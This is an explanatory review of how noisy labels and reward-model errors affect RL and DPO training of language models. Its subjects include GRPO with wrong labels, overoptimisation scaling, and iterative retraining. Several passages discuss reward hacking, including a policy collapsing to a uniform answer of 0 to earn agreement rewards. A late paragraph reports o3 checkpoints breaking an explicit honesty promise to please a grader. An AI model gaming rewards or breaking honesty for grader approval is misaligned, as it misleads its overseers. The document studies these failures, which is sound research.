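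On the cleaned data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained with wrong labels than with correct ones. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two mathematics competitions. The average loss grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. Wrong labels did no better than rewarding the format alone, and on some tests did up to 5.6 points worse. Shao and colleagues had found that wrong labels did about ten points better than the format reward, so the correct answers hidden in their data may explain much of that advantage.

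I would be more careful about the gap between wrong and correct labels, which grew from 5 points in the original study to 9.

The results being compared come from two different training set-ups. Zhu and Kang made only one update per batch, so clipping would rarely have had any effect. Some of the difference may therefore come from the set-up rather than the cleaner labels.

Training with random whole numbers in the answer key was far worse than training with wrong answers from the model. It left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. Most groups would contain no match and cause no update. But when one answer in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is 3.9, so the few updates that happen strongly reinforce lucky guesses, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

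The two studies made and tested their wrong labels differently:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | The model's most common wrong answer out of 96 | A wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Check that it is wrong | A checking program | GPT-5 Pro, a checking program, a GPT-5 judge and manual samples |
| Training problems | 2,048 that the model solves some of the time | 12,769 |
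| Test accuracy | Average of 16 randomly sampled answers | One answer, always taking the likeliest next word-piece |
| Main comparison | The starting model and clean labels | Clean labels and a format-only reward |

Rahman and colleagues' labels could contain correct answers too. Checking programs often reject right answers written in an unexpected form, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. An answer that a model gives often is also more likely to be right than a rare one. Keeping only problems that the model sometimes solves reduces this risk, since the program must have accepted at least one answer to each. Even if 16.4% of the replaced labels were correct, 59% of all labels would still be wrong at a nominal corruption rate of 70%, so mislabeled correct answers alone can't explain the result.

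The findings mostly do not conflict, because a model can gain 20 points from training and still end up 9 points below a model trained on clean labels. Rahman and colleagues emphasise the gain, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the shortfall. The way they tested accuracy probably matters too, because training that only makes a model less random helps more when the test samples answers at random. When Zhu and Kang gave their models several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than its starting model.

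The two groups do disagree about moderate noise. Rahman and colleagues describe results at 30% noise as close to those without noise, while Zhu and Kang found a measurable loss at 20–30% and no safe level of noise. A loss of a few points would fit both descriptions.

Zhu and Kang's database experiment is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the labels, because people made the mistakes. They trained five models, from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the same 600 examples with the original labels and with corrected ones. Training on the original labels, 62% of which were wrong, gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The test set had been corrected too, which matters because nearly a third of its original answers needed changes. Larger models also lost accuracy. The five included Qwen models, so tolerating wrong rewards in maths does not guarantee that a model will tolerate them in other tasks.

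### Correcting GRPO for known error rates

Like the loss corrections for preference pairs, noise-corrected GRPO tries to undo random errors whose rates are known. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, first set aside 20% of the training problems. They take the correct solutions, spoil half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs, and count how often the reward model accepts a spoiled solution or rejects a correct one. Training on the remaining problems then replaces each reward r with

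(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

For one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, the estimates were ρ⁺ = 0.02 and ρ⁻ = 0.392. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.67 instead of 1, and a rejected one gets −0.03 instead of 0. Right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with perfect rewards.

In ordinary GRPO the correction has no effect, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the average still cancels the ρ⁺ in the numerator, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. With AceMath that multiplies the advantages by 1.7, which amounts to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. Neither version changes which answers in a group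 the update favours.

Restoring the balance between reward and penalty can still be useful. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty, noisy rewards make training settle at a lower accuracy however long it runs. Their results on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, all point the right way:

| Policy | Reward model | Dr. GRPO | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
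| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

Chance may account for a good part of these gains. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO with only the reward replaced, which by their own algebra is equivalent to training without the correction, but accuracy still differed between the two by 3.7 points with one reward model and 0.8 with the other. In a test with artificial flips, corrected training of Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, more than five points above the run with perfect rewards, though the correction should at best match that run. They suggest that the correction can also act as regularisation.

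Zhu and Kang tested five other modifications of GRPO with half the labels wrong. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. One of them, PGFC, corrects for error rates, but it failed even when given the true rates. It also did not help consistently on the database task.

Zhu and Kang did not test noise-corrected GRPO, so the two results do not directly conflict, but there is good reason to expect the method to fail on the same data. It assumes that J is positive for every problem. When the key lists a wrong answer, the program rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so for that problem ρ⁻ is 1 and J is negative. Dividing by a positive average J then strengthens the push in the wrong direction. Their maths runs also had no KL penalty, so there was no balance between reward and penalty to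 restore.

VIMPO (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needs no error rates. It trains the policy so that the sum of its log-probability ratios over an answer, much like DPO's implicit reward, tracks the answer's reward minus the group average. It then uses the ratios for individual tokens to decide which parts of an answer to reinforce. Kang and colleagues independently flipped 25% of rewards while training Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 35.9% with VIMPO and 32.2% with GRPO, compared with 39.5% and 37.4% under clean rewards. VIMPO's wider lead under noise is encouraging, but they ran one seed and stopped the noisy runs after 200 steps, well before the clean ones. Shorter runs also favour VIMPO because it learns faster.

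### What carries over to preference training

The distinction between independent and repeated errors also applies to preference-based training, because corrections built for independent flips can't fix a repeated mistake in either kind of training. The starting model probably matters there too, although these studies measured its importance on reasoning tasks, not conversation.

The tolerance of 70% wrong labels does not carry over to preference-based training, because a preference pair has only two possible labels. When 70% of the labels are wrong, the model learns the opposite preference. An answer key with 70% wrong entries, by contrast, still gives many correct rewards. There is also little evidence that random preference labels bring out hidden ability. In experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler, a policy trained on random labels did worse than its starting model, though that model was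 small and old.

Other parts of this work depend on knowing the correct answers. El Mansouri and colleagues used them to measure error rates, and Zhu and Kang used them to correct the labels. A chatbot developer could pay experts to relabel a sample of pairs, but the experts would disagree about some of them, and an average error rate would not reveal a shared preference for long answers. The developer could adopt the controls more easily. Training a second policy on shuffled preference labels, or on a simple rule such as "prefer the tidier format", would show how much of an improvement depends on the real labels.

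Having a key also protects against a failure that Rahman and colleagues saw when they removed it and instead rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for agreeing with the most common answer in its own group. On science questions, the model improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. In one example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave its final answer as 0, the same answer it gave to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel. Every answer in the group agreed, so they all earned the full reward. The model could use this trick on every problem, whereas a wrong entry in a fixed key can mislead the policy on one problem.

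## Fixed errors and the pressure of optimisation

A fixed error in the reward model does more harm when training optimises more strongly for high scores. A reward model that slightly overrates padding changes little in a short run with a strong KL penalty, but in a long run with a weak penalty it can produce a policy that pads nearly every answer.

### How the KL penalty scales an error

As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), up to rescaling, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model scores one answer 0.5 points too high, the odds of that answer relative to any correctly scored answer rise by a factor of exp(0.5/β), which is 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. Zero-mean noise that is redrawn each time an answer is scored does not change the optimal policy, because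 the objective depends only on each answer's average score.

Take the policy that pads one answer in ten. Let a padded answer be truly 0.3 points worse, and let the reward model overrate padding by 0.5 points, so that padded answers come out 0.2 points ahead. The ideal policy then looks like this:

| β | Padded answers, correct scores | Padded answers, with the overscore | Gold reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
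| 1 | 7.6% | 11.9% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 45% | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 86% | 0.26 |

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the loss in the last column for any error. Write e for an answer's proxy reward minus its gold reward. Their formula rearranges to

gold reward lost = −Cov( gold reward, exp(e/β) ) / average of exp(e/β)

The covariance measures whether two quantities rise together. Both it and the average are taken over answers from a policy trained on the gold reward. The loss is large when the overrated answers are also the worse ones. An error that adds the same amount to every answer's reward causes no loss. An error that is independent of quality doesn't lower the gold reward either, but it increases KL divergence because the policy moves away from the reference model towards features that don't improve its answers.

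According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. The factor exp(e/β) does grow this way, but the loss itself can never exceed the range of the gold reward. In the padding example, the loss grows about tenfold as β falls from 1 to 0.1, and it can't exceed 0.3.

The formula also assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum for every prompt, which does not happen in real training. With Wolf and colleagues' β of 0.0001, an overscore of 0.5 would multiply an answer's odds by e⁵⁰⁰⁰. At such settings the penalty hardly matters, and the length of the run limits the damage. In experiments on summaries and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained much less reward for their KL divergence than the theoretical limit allows, while best-of-n came close to it. They did not test the gap formula, or their related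 theorem about averaging reward models, by training policies on flawed rewards.

A developer with some gold scores could still use the formula to compare reward models before training, because it requires answers only from the starting model, usually fewer than a thousand per prompt. When β is small, which is when the reward model's errors matter most, the estimates converge more slowly because a few very high-scoring answers dominate the averages.

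### The measured curves

The standard measurement of overoptimisation is the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. They found that two simple curves describe the gain in gold reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, where a sets the early gains and b sets the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If the curves held that far, best-of-n would lose its entire gain at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning would at about 7.4 times.

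The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they checked it at up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right for very small d, where it has an infinite slope, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy trained by reinforcement learning, a was the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The peak gold reward depends exponentially on a/b, so a small drop in b can raise it considerably. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.30, the gold reward peaks at 3.1 points, at a KL divergence of 106. Lowering b to 0.25 raises the peak to 5.0 points, at a KL divergence of 403.

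Training on four times as many preference comparisons also raised the gold reward substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about the same. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

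They also found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the ideal formula, in which β determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

Random-looking errors cannot explain why the gold reward eventually falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Selecting answers with high proxy rewards then raises the gold reward by a constant share of the apparent gain:

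variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error)

If the error has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, 80% of the apparent gain is real, no matter how hard one selects. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

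In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove in their main theorem that, as n grows, the gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. In the abstract they call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but steady improvement is also possible under the theorem.

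The theorem as stated covers any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy reward lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n picks a good answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, 1% at n = 50 and almost always at n = 100,000, so the average gold reward rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises, which seems a reasonable description of padding. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before.

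### Overoptimisation with DPO

When a reward model only labels which of two answers is better, an overscore matters only if it reverses their order. An extra 0.5 points for the worse answer changes nothing if the better answer's true lead is larger than that. If the lead is smaller, the label is wrong every time the pair comes up. Because the labels for that pair always agree, its DPO loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of the worse answer grows. Training can therefore turn a false lead of 0.01 points into a near-certain preference, unless it stops early or other pairs counteract the error.

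DPO can also overoptimise without any reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of Reddit summaries with human labels. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the results against the summaries in the dataset.

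With all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of the data. The smallest model started to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fit these win rates fairly well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, had a similar error. The data clearly show that win rates rise and then fall, but they do not show that DPO follows the same law as reinforcement learning.

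Another cause is probably that a preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the DPO loss depends only on the answers in it. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible answers, where raters compared the first two twice and disagreed. The loss is the same whether the policy divides its probability between those two or puts nearly all of it on the third, which nobody has judged. In a small simulation, all three losses shifted probability towards answers outside the data. Iterative DPO can correct some of this, because the reward model scores such answers once the policy writes them, but those scores may be wrong too.

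### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that more accurate reward models often fail to produce better policies, although they should if fixed errors cause the damage. They trained three sizes of T5 to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training to get a range of accuracies, such as 64% to 77% for factuality. When they then trained policies with PPO, moderately accurate reward models gave the best results on all three tasks.

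This is weak evidence against training with the most accurate reward model. The reward models that scored the final policies were 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best ones used in training. Only one of the many saved versions of the reward model is the most accurate, so by chance alone the best policy would often come from training with a different version. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but their experiments do not isolate that cause. They used a single dataset and one reward-model architecture.

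*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains this more precisely. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens each answer in proportion to how far its reward lies from the average. If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same reward, the updates are tiny, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Reward variance measures how much the scores vary across the policy's own answers to a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as this variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles the lower bound on the time needed.

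To test this, the researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also used the gold reward and a compressed version of it, which kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. The policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
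| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained 100% on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, because they exclude the gold reward itself. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained models in exactly the same order, so only the compressed gold reward can separate the two explanations. It does so quite clearly, because the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate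 reward models.

High variance in a reward model's scores mostly speeds up training. Early on, training on one of the proxies even worked better than training on the gold reward itself, but in longer runs the gold reward of policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. Its own scores rose the most, without a matching rise in the gold reward. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not fix low variance, because it also amplifies the sampling noise in the updates.

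The variance argument does not apply when training uses only rankings. For best-of-n, the paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. It leaves losses such as DPO's for future work, but in standard iterative DPO, compressing the scores without changing their order leaves every pair and label the same, so it produces the same policy. The spread of the scores does matter if they contain fresh noise, because smaller gaps then lead to more flipped labels, or if the method drops or weights pairs by score gap. Otherwise, the result depends on the reward model's accuracy on the pairs that the method forms.

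### Advantages that could change sign

Shang and colleagues propose an accuracy measure that excludes misrankings unlikely to do harm. If the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but still scores it below the policy's average score, the bad answer's advantage is negative, so training will probably not reinforce it. The measure also discounts errors on answers that the policy almost never writes. A developer has to recalculate it for each policy.

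Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build a training method, SignCert-PO, on the same idea. It estimates how easily each answer's advantage could change sign. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. The smallest change to those weights that would flip an advantage is

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group average

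Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average, giving Δ values of 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first answer keeps 60% of its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −1, so the update makes it less likely instead of more likely. The method reverses the update in this way for a chosen share of each batch, 40% in one set of runs, although the paper describes it as down-weighting.

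The researchers tested it with gold reward models as judges. The table shows win rates against human-written answers. The three alternatives in the last column are an ensemble and two other methods for limiting overoptimisation.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best of three alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
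| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| General requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| General requests, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, though some of its leads are within the variation between seeds. It helped most where ordinary training went badly wrong. With Pythia 1B, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's answers fell towards 50% under Dr. GRPO but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. Even at its best point, the Dr. GRPO run did worse than SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time, but it does not replace the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed at β = 0.001.

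Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every method by its gold win rate, which a developer would not have. The method looks for advantages that a small change in the reward model would reverse, so it may miss a firmly learned preference for padding. Answers with a larger Δ agreed with the gold model more often on average, but the reward model could still make a few strong, consistent errors, which are the ones a policy can exploit most.

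Gao and colleagues thought their policies were not capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and warned that their curves might break down for policies that were. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training, and fine-tuned them on invented documents about what the grader rewards. They found that later versions tended to side with the grader more. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

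## Whether errors grow or shrink over repeated rounds

A common worry about iterative DPO is that a small labelling error becomes a large one if training repeats often enough. Fu and Xue, for instance, argue that wrong preference signals pass from each round to the next and grow along the way. The argument has three premises:

1. The same faulty source labels the answers in every round, so its mistakes repeat.
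2. Each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model, so nothing penalises the drift that has already happened.
3. The policy writes more and more of the answers that the reward model overrates, so more of the labels are wrong.

Each premise holds in some training set-ups and fails in others.

### How an error adds up

If every round finds the exact optimum under the KL penalty, each round multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), up to rescaling. If each round's result becomes the next round's reference, the factor after k rounds is exp(kr/β), which is what a single round would give with a penalty of β/k. If the reference stays fixed, later rounds have the same optimum as the first and change nothing.

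Suppose a policy pads one answer in ten, and β = 0.1. Padded answers are truly 0.3 points worse than unpadded ones, but the reward model scores them 0.2 points higher.

| Padded answers after | Padding overrated, fixed reference | Padding overrated, moved reference | Correct scores, moved reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 45% | 45% | 0.6% |
| Round 2 | 45% | 86% | 0.03% |
| Round 3 | 45% | 98% | below 0.01% |

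A fixed error in the reward model compounds when the reference model changes between rounds, but correct preferences compound in the same way. Changing the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model a little more each round.

Errors that are independent from round to round, by contrast, matter less with repetition, as long as there is still something correct to learn. Suppose that each round's labels give unpadded answers an average lead of 0.3 points, with a random error of standard deviation 0.3. After one round, the chance that the policy has learned to prefer padding is 16%. After four rounds, the leads add up to 1.2 points, but the random errors partly cancel and their total has a standard deviation of only 0.6, so the chance falls to 2%.

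Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but the pushes from successive rounds still add up if they point the same way.

### Random flips over three rounds

Fu and Xue (May 2026) tested fresh errors with a moving reference. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, then ran three rounds of DPO using 12,000 training examples. After each round, the policy wrote new answers to the training prompts, the reward model UltraRM-13B ranked them, and the researchers swapped the labels on a random share of the pairs. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model, so a 50% win rate means no change.

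| Flip rate | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | Merged reference, round 2 | Merged reference, round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

The steady decline in the bottom row is what the calculation above predicts for a consistent error, because at 70% noise the labels on average reverse the preference in every round. Fu and Xue instead take it as a sign that noise accumulates.

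The 50% row is a better test of whether random errors accumulate, because its labels are entirely random. After three rounds of training on them, the policy was only one point below its starting model, so the errors did little lasting damage.

In the remaining rows, at flip rates of 10% and 30%, the win rate rose and then fell by about two points in the third round. A win rate measured on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither fall is convincing alone. Other measurements at 10% suggest that the policy did get worse in that round. On 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset the policy had not trained on, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. A length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own answers fell from 28.7% to 23.4%. It is hard to see why inherited random errors would cause these falls at a flip rate of 10% and have hardly any such effect at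 50%. The cause may be ordinary overoptimisation or an unlucky run, which can't be ruled out because Fu and Xue report no spread for these figures.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the reward model's own mistakes. UltraRM supplied both the labels and the reported "gold" scores in every run, including the one with no flips, so there was no other labeller for comparison.

### Merging past policies into the reference

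The remedy that Fu and Xue propose, TPMM-DPO, changes the reference model. In place of the latest policy alone, the reference is a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far:

θ_ref = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_Tθ_T

The weights α are positive and add up to one. Training freezes the old policies and learns only the weights, so that the merged model gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. An extra term rewards spreading the weight over several policies.

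Averaging the reference with the original model restores some of the penalty on earlier drift. In the worked DPO example, the pair began its second round with a margin of 0.5 under a fixed reference and 0 under a moved one. A reference halfway between the original model and the first-round policy would give a margin of roughly 0.25, if averaging the parameters roughly averages the log-probabilities.

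With 10% of labels flipped, the merged reference reached 68.4% in the third round, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary method and 65.9% for rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate. A plain average of past policies reached 63.7%. Learning the weights without the term that spreads them gave 63.0%, because nearly all the weight went to one policy.

The benefit of the merged reference has little to do with noise. It added 6.9 points over the ordinary method with no flips, 8.7 at a flip rate of 10%, and 5.7 at 30%. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 30% cost the ordinary method 10.7 points and the merged one 11.9. The merged reference seems to be a better reference in general, and its policy had more to lose because it scored higher without flips.

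### Where each round starts

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* studies how drift carries over from one round to the next without a reward model. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. They then ran repeated rounds of DPO, always marking the newest model's answer as preferred and the original model's answer as rejected. This rule favours the trait in every pair, so it acts like an error that stays the same in every round.

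When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, optimism and mysticism grew at most settings and became extreme in some runs. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth ended after the second cycle. The restarted runs still trained on answers from the previous cycle's model, which passed the traits on but apparently wasn't enough to amplify them.

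The growth was sometimes hard to notice. GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers, still rated many of the amplified models as coherent, although in one example the average sentence had become very short by the fourth cycle. Amplification was much rarer with plain imitation than with DPO. When models trained on documents their predecessors had written, only 12 of 270 runs met the study's definition of amplification, a rise of at least 15 points out of 100.

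These experiments, which used only 12 test questions per trait, support the claim that drift builds up when training continues from the last model. They cannot show how much of the drift comes from the missing penalty, because restarting a cycle resets both the policy's weights and the reference model.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a paper on models that take images and text, points out that a fixed reference also has a drawback.

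When the policy already gives a preferred answer far more probability than the fixed reference does, the margin is large and the gradient is almost zero, so the pair has little further effect on training, whether or not its label is correct. At β = 0.1, for example, a gap of 50 between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected answers gives a margin of 5 and a gradient weight of 0.7%. Updating the reference restores the gradient for both correct and incorrect labels.

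### Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

A reward model that stays fixed throughout a run repeats its errors, but the language model being trained does not necessarily get worse. In experiments by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, the win rate rose in each of three rounds with a fixed reward model.

Wolf and colleagues studied reward models that change with the policy. Each of their four rounds added gold labels for 1,000 pairs of the latest policy's answers. The proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The researchers varied which labels the proxy trained on, how they combined the proxies from different rounds, and where the policy started.

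Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar distances, and the proxy's scores were much closer to the gold model's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained at the end. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence, so the policy could still produce answers that the retrained proxy scored wrongly.

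Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Part of that advantage came from having more data, since the pool had grown to 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. But a proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs also did far better than the first-round proxy, which was trained on the same number. Labels on a trained policy's answers were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's answers. This supports the third premise because it means the first proxy was weakest on the kind of answer that training produces, and it also shows that new labels can repair this weakness.

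The repair relied on labels that were correct by definition. If human annotators favour long answers in every round, retraining on their labels teaches the same preference again. Besides length and hedging biases, Fein and colleagues found that strong reward models can favour the style of particular language models and answers in a particular position. A newer reward model may therefore share errors with older ones.

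In the runs above, the policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model every round. When it instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was still getting new gold labels. Restarted policies improved every round with the same method of choosing labels.

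Wolf and colleagues attribute the harm to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy writes nearly the same answer every time, the answers differ too little for a better reward model to help much. The harm here came mostly from the policy's starting point. The KL penalty can't explain much of the difference, because β was only 0.0001.

In one set of experiments, starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the policy trained from it improved the average result over the rounds, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover. Restarting from the original policy each round is safer, but it loses whatever the previous policy had learned correctly.

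Averaging the scores of all the proxy reward models trained so far gave no significant gain over using the latest one. Averaging their parameters, which takes less compute to run, did about as well. The older proxies had been trained on answers from earlier policies, so their training data was less relevant to the current policy's answers. With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score helped more, and by the fourth round both did nearly as well as pooling the data.

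In the theory of this kind of retraining, a reward model is stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimised against it would produce the same reward model again. Repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO does not generally satisfy this condition, so the narrowing of the gap over the four rounds in their experiments is not guaranteed to continue.

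### More samples admit more false positives

When the policy writes more answers per prompt, the reward model has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a program that checks answers has a 2% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one of 8 wrong answers is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%, and for 64 wrong answers it is 73%. If the policy cannot solve the problem, any accepted answer is a false positive, and training will treat it as the preferred one.

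The danger is mostly confined to hard problems. If the policy is right half the time, only 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, 66% of them are. Sampling more does not change these percentages for a given problem, but it brings more hard problems into the training data, because a problem yields a preference pair only once some answer passes. (With a fixed error, repeating the same wrong answer gives the same verdict, so the number of different wrong answers matters more than the total.)

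*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably a program could grade Qwen3-8B's answers to maths problems by matching them to a key. Three people with mathematics PhDs re-examined 100 accepted answers from each of three groups of problems, sorted by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer. They rejected 28% of the answers from problems that needed at most two attempts, 35% from those that needed three or four, and 49% from those that needed five to eight. Two language models used as judges found fewer false positives but the same trend. These judges were also instructed to reject right answers with unsound reasoning, and if the experts applied a similar standard, many of the answers they rejected were lucky guesses.

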